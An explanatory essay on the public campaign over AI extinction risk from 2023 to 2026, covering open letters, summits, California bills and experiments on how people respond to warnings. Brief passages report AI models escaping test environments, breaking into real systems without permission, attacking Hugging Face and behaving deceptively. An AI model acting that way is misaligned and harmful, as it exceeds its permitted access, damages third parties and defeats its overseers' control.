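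The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, according to MIRI. A Fox News reporter quoted it at a White House briefing, where people laughed. Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even nuclear strikes. Within two days he had written more than a thousand words of clarification. He said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, that every effective law or treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he was being honest about the consequences of his proposal. This is a fair reading of his article, but far fewer people will have read the clarification than the sentence about the airstrike, as Vaughan's account of how messages lose detail would predict.

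The third warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. It is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

| | Pause letter | *TIME* article | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Death of everyone on Earth | Human extinction |
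| Demand | A pause of at least six months | An indefinite global ban, backed by force | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Who signed | More than 1,100 people at launch | Yudkowsky alone | More than 350 people at launch |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | None | All three |

### Why the shortest statement had the strongest list

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement. So did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, along with Bengio, Russell and Norvig. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the list included the two most cited computer scientists, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

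Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a list of 30 possible remedies would have diluted the message. Experts who disagreed about the remedies could still agree there was a danger. The centre also approached a few eminent researchers first and then circulated the statement inside the companies, so employees asked to sign could see that Hinton already had. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private.

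Signing the extinction statement committed people to very little, which must have mattered at least as much. A chief executive who signed the pause letter would have had to stop work or look like a hypocrite, but one who signed the extinction statement could keep training models. The 2015 letter had attracted researchers with mild language about the danger. The 2023 statement made only a mild demand but explicitly named extinction as a risk, so experts' willingness to sign it was a real change.

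The strong list of signatories had a drawback, because listeners may suspect a motive when the people who sell a product warn that it could kill everyone. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be more hype, and cited critics who wanted attention for the harm AI was already doing.

### What the warnings changed

On 29 March 2023, the day most people first heard of the pause letter, the British government published a plan for AI that proposed no new regulator and said little about catastrophe. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement in full, but added that people need not lose sleep over the danger. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including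 the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The warnings clearly helped to bring about this summit, since Sunak, its host, quoted one of them to explain why he was holding it. But he had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, and he wanted Britain to look like a leader in the industry. The pause letter also had some influence elsewhere in Europe. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament cited it when they called for a world summit, though they distanced themselves from its more alarming passages.

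The UK's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched around the time of the summit, had more mixed origins. It grew out of a £100 million task force that the government had announced in April, partly to build up British AI. Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run the task force. Hogarth had just written a widely read article in the *Financial Times* about slowing the race to "God-like AI", so public writing about the danger probably helped to turn the project towards safety. But the project needed insiders to make it work. Transformer attributes many of this period's gains to people who had moved quietly into government and think tanks, and notes that the institute recruited technical staff from leading AI companies.

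The evidence that the warnings led to the American institute is weaker. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the same time. His officials had been working on AI policy since before ChatGPT, and most of the order dealt with matters such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. An aide told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. The warnings may have strengthened the parts of the order about the largest models, but Biden would almost certainly have issued some order without them.

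Polls don't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the technology either. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025. All three warnings came out during the rise, but in the same months most people first used a chatbot and there was a lot of news about cheating and lost jobs. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll was carried out two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have influenced it. AI remained a low priority compared with other issues, and hardly anyone named it when pollsters asked about the country's most important problem.

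### Ó hÉigeartaigh's caution

In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks who had signed the pause letter, worried that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". His concern was what would happen if dangerous AI took longer to arrive than the public now expected. He did not think it had been wrong to seek attention, and accepted that the world might need all the attention the campaign had drawn.

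He thought it would most likely take more than ten years, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, though he could not rule out a shorter time. News coverage, however, gave a strong impression of urgency, and politicians had risked some of their reputation on the issue. He asked readers to imagine those politicians in 2028. In his scenario, AI has brought many benefits and some of the harms that critics of the industry predicted, but nothing close to extinction. The fuss of 2023 looks a bit silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 warning about resource exhaustion, came to look to many people. But the most dangerous period is just beginning, and leaders who remember the embarrassment are harder to persuade than they were the first time.

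He made several suggestions:

- Advocates should say plainly that nobody knows when AI could threaten human survival, and that it may take well over a decade. They should explain that the work has to start now because it is slow and because early decisions have lasting effects.
- They should not gloat about winning the public debate, which they might lose again within five years.
- They should cooperate with researchers on present harms, such as bias, who might well look like the ones who had been right. Both groups wanted outside testing, legal liability and oversight of powerful companies.
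- They should not assume that everyone now agreed, because most AI researchers probably still did not see an imminent danger.
- They should plan for the political fallout if the warnings came to embarrass the politicians who had repeated them.

One reader objected that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years away, so nobody in 2033 would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected the warnings to look foolish, because people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster tend to conclude that it is safe.

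He was right that political support was fragile. It weakened in less than two years, well before 2028, the year he had imagined. He was also right that the famous signatures had made the consensus look stronger than it was, as the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggests. His advice about present harms looks good too, since families have sued AI companies over chatbots that they say encouraged their children to kill themselves.

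There is less evidence for the process he feared. Some politicians argued that the alarm had been false. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. But elections, competition with China and the hope of investment explain the change of policy better than embarrassment, and no prominent politician seems to have lost office for warning about AI. The public has not relaxed either. A poll that Transformer cited in spring 2026 found that American voters viewed AI, on balance, even less favourably than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. AI's rapid progress so far also supports the reader who expected it to stay impressive, though 2028 is still more than a year away.

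### More press, or fewer and better conversations?

In the weeks after the pause letter, other advocates wanted much more coverage. They argued that a news story usually lasts only days, so people who understood the problem should accept almost every interview. They thought a clumsy explanation would do little harm, because most readers would remember only that AI might kill everyone, and legislators who wanted details would ask an expert. They also thought one hostile article would matter little if several serious ones followed.

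This may be right about what readers remember, but it makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's problem worse. A reader who remembers only "AI could kill us all" forgets the caveat that nobody knows when, and will treat every uneventful year as evidence against the claim.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a 2025 forum post, leans towards talking to policymakers and experts instead of the general public, for three main reasons. A small audience makes the issue less likely to divide the parties, and if it does, the party that opposes safety measures will be hard to work with. Most people care about dangers they can see in daily life, and the first visible harm from AI might come too late. Lobbying officials is also quicker than changing the opinions of millions, which matters if time is short. The post cites biological weapons and asteroids as dangers that officials handle without popular demand. It concedes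 that AI had already become political without much of a public campaign, and that the climate movement has won support for action against a distant danger.

The asteroid example is not very reassuring, because companies profit from AI, while no industry profits from asteroid impacts. Still, public pressure has sometimes succeeded against AI companies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht attributes this to genuine popular opposition, which reached senators through people like Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. But Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and musicians, so the vote is better evidence for the power of public opinion than for the influence of extinction warnings.

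ControlAI has combined the two approaches by advertising to the public and sending politicians unsolicited emails asking for a meeting. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and that 112 of them, roughly three in four, supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. This is evidence against the belief that talk of extinction puts politicians off. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be unusually open-minded, and Parliament had not passed a law of the kind ControlAI wants.

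### Accelerationists and the argument about motives

Some people in the technology industry opposed the warnings on principle. Effective accelerationism, a loose online movement named in parody of effective altruism, began in 2022 and grew quickly in 2023. Its supporters wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and called their opponents "doomers" and "decels".

Andreessen, the investor, made the more influential case a week after the extinction statement, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He drew on the history of Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally once it was banned. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from smaller competitors. The signatures that had made the extinction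 statement impressive also supported his argument. That October his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

Publicity partly caused this hostility, because Andreessen was answering warnings that had just been front-page news. But other events also damaged the reputation of people who worried about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had given heavily to effective altruist causes, was arrested for fraud in December 2022. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had links to effective altruism, and many people in the industry blamed the movement for the chaos.

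### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model contributed to a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. An organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so opponents could easily connect the bill to the previous year's warnings.

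OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did Ng and the prominent AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Many of their objections were practical. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't control what others do with it, so it might face lawsuits over changes strangers made. Some opponents also told start-up founders that they could go to prison under the bill. This was misleading, because the penalty for perjury covered only false statements to the state. Wiener later removed that penalty. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill, and after Wiener weakened it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

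Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public a false sense of security because smaller models could be just as dangerous. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not against regulating the industry.

A comparison with a later bill suggests that cost did more than the extinction warnings to defeat SB 1047. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener about catastrophic danger from AI, including from models that escape their developers' control. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the liability for disasters that companies had most disliked. Warnings of extinction were at least as prominent when Newsom signed it as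 they had been a year earlier. The new bill also drew on a report that he had requested in the meantime from a group led partly by Li.

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Nobody promoted it with talk of human extinction, but businesses still lobbied hard against it, and in August 2025 legislators postponed it before it had taken effect. Companies tend to resist expensive rules whatever the reason for them. Also in August 2025, investors and AI executives put over $100 million into political committees to support candidates friendly to the industry.

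The publicity did make it easier for opponents of SB 1047 to call it a doomer bill and discuss science fiction instead of its provisions. This may have lost the bill some support among engineers and politicians with no money at stake, but there is no good way to measure how much.

### A change of tone in Paris

The second large summit after Bletchley, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This was close to Andreessen's argument about bootleggers.

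The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, even though it said very little about catastrophic danger. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Trump had already cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing advanced models.

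The warnings of 2023 can't explain much of this. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order as part of a general attack on regulation, and Vance criticised European rules on privacy and online content in the same speech. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, which made governments more afraid of falling behind. The publicity probably did contribute to Vance's scorn for safety, since politicians rarely mock an idea voters have never heard of. But Trump would still have won the election, and DeepSeek would still have released its model, if the campaign had been quieter.

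### Back to the public in autumn 2025

MIRI had meanwhile prepared a much larger appeal to the public. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. It wanted to "shatter" the range of opinions that people consider acceptable, rather than shift it. MIRI rejected advice to be more diplomatic, and its communications manager gave three reasons: many other groups were already offering a diluted message, audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and a demand this large would succeed only if politicians understood the full danger.

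MIRI aimed the strategy mainly at politicians and their advisers, and at the public because politicians listen to voters. It did not expect to convince most people with recognised credentials in AI and did not think it needed to, which was nearly the reverse of what Bostrom had wanted ten years earlier. It still wanted to debate technical specialists, who would hold it to a high standard. It decided not to organise protests, and to look for another spokesperson rather than make Yudkowsky more famous. It also planned a short book for general readers.

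Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book argues that companies do not understand the AI systems they train, so a superhuman system would probably acquire goals that nobody chose and pursue them at humanity's expense. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in its first week. Supporters had urged one another to pre-order it because advance orders count towards first-week sales, so the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI organised people who already agreed with it.

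Reviews were divided. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear and took it seriously, and the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recommended the book. Stephen Marche in *The New York Times* compared reading it to being locked in a room with annoying college students, and *New Scientist* told its readers that AI was not going to kill them all. Some reviewers who were worried about AI thought the book did not justify so much certainty. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* had warned in 2023 that listeners who hear of a 99% chance of doom decide the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the number. But a more careful title would probably have sold fewer copies.

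Some activists went further. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office that September, because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Transformer reported that AI protests were often tiny, and quoted the head of PauseAI US, who said people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, pointed to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked roads in 2021. The public disliked them, but the lab's research found that they drew much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups benefited. Rogers added that violence can discredit a whole movement. In November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after someone linked to the group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

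The Future of Life Institute released another open letter on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the ban had no end date, and it did not cover ordinary AI products. The institute had gathered an unusual mixture of signatories, including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. This made the statement hard to dismiss as the work of one party. Over 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

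Bengio and Russell signed again, and so did Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement but did not sign this one.

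## Experiments on how people respond to AI warnings

The people who wrote the AI warnings of 2023 to 2025 mostly had to guess how the public would react, based on conversations, comments below articles and their memory of what had persuaded them personally. Researchers and campaign groups have since tested some of these guesses by showing people different messages and questioning them afterwards.

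### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings often said that talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial whose writers called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and wanted people to discuss actual risks instead. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made the same complaint in September, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

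*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the complaint into several claims, including that the warnings increase hype and investment, and that hype and investment take attention away from present harms. Both are open to doubt, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, and people can invest more in a technology without caring less about those it harms.

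Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract ordinary readers from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about extinction, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If extinction warnings distract people, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

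The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. Figures in bold were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
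| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction, and it just missed significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop of that size would probably have shown up. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

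This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop a reader from worrying about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and suggests that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The rise in Study 1 fits that, but Study 3 did not clearly confirm it.

Institutions may behave differently from readers, because a reader can rate both dangers seven out of ten, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Lennard mainly objects to what executives choose to discuss, and an experiment on readers can't settle that complaint.

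### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They want a public movement that will eventually reduce catastrophic risks too, so their disagreement with MIRI is about how to start one.

Their evidence begins with a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

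The researchers sorted respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions, and recommended two groups that were worried about AI and politically active:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated and use AI a lot. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, richer and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about society and future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

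These people may be easier to mobilise than most, but the researchers chose them partly because they already vote, protest or sign petitions. The survey doesn't show which message would mobilise them.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs were the most compelling overall, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

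This method ranks the themes reliably but doesn't show whether any of the messages works, because one theme has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. If the jobs messages would persuade 30% of people to sign a petition and the extinction messages 25%, extinction would still come last. The experiment had no control group, and nobody counted actual signatures.

The recommendations also go beyond the results. They include mental health among the subjects to lead with, although its messages scored poorly. This was largely because of one strange message about an AI therapist; people picked the other two as most and least compelling about equally often. The researchers attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's tendency to push away reminders of death, but admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Their data on Google searches are more suggestive. Searches for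 "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with the news of a 16-year-old's suicide.

A campaign about everyday harms may win only laws about everyday harms. An age limit on chatbots, for example, might protect some teenagers, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control during testing. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could stall at such measures, which might satisfy the public too early. They hope campaigners will push for compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could help with both kinds of danger.

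Some evidence suggests that voters would accept this. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. In the survey, 70% wanted companies held liable if their AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters apparently accept laws that cover unfamiliar harms as well as familiar ones. But fining a company afterwards would be of little use if nobody recovered from the catastrophe.

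### What a short text or a lecture can do

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. The texts presented experts' warnings, the tendency of AI systems to pursue goals too literally, an analogy with a rich eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company, and a story in which people gradually lose control. Participants spent about three minutes on the task. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

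These percentages are hard to interpret. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their opinions, without measuring those opinions beforehand. The possible answers included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned". There was no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and relatives.

The story scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text on literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With only 25 readers per text, chance could easily explain this gap (p = 0.18). Wilson describes an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate impact on concern, but this statistic measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how much they changed readers' concern. A study would need more than 200 people to detect a difference of that size reliably. The test shows little more than that many people will say a short text has worried them.

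Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned people before and after they read about AI. Their main experiment compared descriptions of AI in human terms, such as "how they think", with more mechanical ones, and found little difference. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, though the researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the questions differed before and after. The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for the many campaigners who are asking governments to require more of it.

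A longer appeal did not produce a much larger change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour, including a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered both polls, 29 raised their estimate of the danger, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

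Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before, so they had less reason to change their minds. The study had no control group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public.

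### Messengers and parties

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. After hearing this script, conservatives also found catastrophic risk plausible.

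This suggests that a real event can persuade people who distrust the executives. But Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and the second script had other changes too, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. In the first round, people supported measures such as government testing and a compulsory off switch whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

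Toscano and Stone showed people quotations without saying who had written them. Of the respondents, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's statement was the easiest to agree with, and the study didn't test whether knowing the speaker would change people's answers.

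Scientists may be less useful messengers on AI than on other subjects. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that in national surveys between 2023 and 2025, Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because they believed AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. However, opinions of AI scientists were less political.

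That may not last. Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable, while hardly any favourable opinion remained among Democrats. People may be following a president who promotes the industry, or reacting to their own values, as participants did in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. A poll can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could by attributing the same warning to a Republican for some readers and to a Democrat for others.

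### Fear, hope and dying children

Some advocates tell parents that AI may kill their children. Others prefer to say that people may lose control of the future, and compare humanity to cattle whose farmer decides their fate. They argue that terrified people think badly and may cling to their belief in doom even when offered a solution. Listeners who hear one detailed story of how everyone dies also tend to look for a way to prevent that particular scenario, although a more capable system could find another way to kill everyone. People could also lose control slowly, without any dramatic event.

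However, "losing control" is vague, and many people already feel they have little control over technology. A speaker who expects children to die may also feel dishonest leaving that out.

No well-known experiment seems to have compared the two messages directly. Wilson's story about losing control did best, but not reliably. The nearest test of an appeal to parents comes from research on climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters written by AI, some of them supposedly from the reader's own child. The letters stirred emotions but did not make readers more willing to act, and the child's letters did not do meaningfully better than a stranger's. Trippenbach and colleagues' messages about children did well, but they concerned a present danger to children, which is different from a prediction that all children will die.

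There is even less evidence about hopeful messages. The climate researchers cautiously suggest that describing a good and a bad future together made the good one seem less achievable. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. But that script made the industry's case, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a warning that ends by explaining how to avoid the danger.

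Warning that AI's dangers are close may alarm people less than campaigners expect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers told random groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than the others. People might respond differently to warnings about extinction, but the result is a reason not to exaggerate how soon the danger will come.

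### After the survey ends

These AI studies measured opinions within minutes of a message or, at Harvard, on the same evening. In a 2018 study of newspaper opinion pieces on other topics, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that readers' views on policy were still different a month later. Following up the AI studies after a month would still not test Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear about the effect of years of warnings without a catastrophe.

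Real audiences also hear opposing arguments. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead as a result. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that people took seriously the argument that regulation harms innovation but still supported five proposals to regulate AI. However, one sentence in a questionnaire is mild opposition compared with that of the AI industry's political committees, which can repeat an argument for months and recruit politicians whom voters trust to make it.

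The experiments also provide little evidence about AI researchers, whose reaction mattered most to Bostrom and Baum. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, and the ten self-described experts at Harvard may just have read a lot about the subject.

Toscano and Stone came closest to measuring votes. They randomly varied the party and one AI policy of an imaginary candidate for Congress, and asked people whether the policy would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own side's voters. Support for limiting state AI laws made little difference to Republicans nationally but put off many in Michigan and Louisiana. The researchers advise some scepticism about what people say they would do. None of the policies was about losing control of AI, and a real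 candidate would also have positions on taxes and immigration.

### Rising concern and low salience

Voters can worry about AI and still care more about other issues. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Toscano and Stone found that 38% of parents worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, but 51% worried about their health and 50% about crime.

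This gap can persist while concern grows quickly. The Institute for Family Studies reports that 55% of its respondents found AI threatening or concerning in 2024 and 71% did in January 2026, although it warns against making too much of the comparison. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 voters. The second row is invented, on the assumption that the number who put AI first doubled.

| | 2024 | January 2026 |
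| --- | --- | --- |
| Find AI threatening or concerning | 550 | 710 |
| Consider it the most important issue | 10 | 20 |
| Are worried but care more about another issue | 540 | 690 |

Suppose a candidate opposes new AI rules but has a popular plan to lower prices. The 690 voters in the last row may dislike the candidate's position on AI but still vote for the candidate because of the plan. If half of the 20 who put AI first would have voted for the opponent anyway, the candidate risks losing ten votes, or 1% of the total. That could decide a very close race, but advertising paid for by AI companies might easily win back more than ten votes.

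A dramatic event can raise salience much faster than this, and in the autumn of 2026 pollsters had one to ask about.

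## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and the reaction to it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X (formerly Twitter). The posts drew about 170 million views, although they revealed no technical secrets and more senior people had given much the same warning since 2023. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive had said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and the US president had called the danger a hoax.

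### A request from inside the companies

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to PBS. In the more serious case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in July.

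Later that month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition made every company and country unwilling to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171.

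The signatories asked for the means to slow down, presumably including ways to check that a rival was keeping its promises, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. This cautious wording helped attract senior people, as it had in 2015. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge. An employee who worries privately may assume that colleagues do not, and keep quiet. Once a thousand employees have signed the same statement, each knows that the others are worried too, and the subject becomes easier to raise at work. The statement was also better evidence of opinion inside the companies than the surveys by Grace and by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had mostly reached academics.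 However, it does not show how many employees read it and declined to sign.

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligent AI that could improve itself. He said that the people building it sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private.

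He also explained why people who believe this go on building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought those at Anthropic had, but they trusted nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first, whatever the risk. Coxon thought a private company had no right to take that risk.

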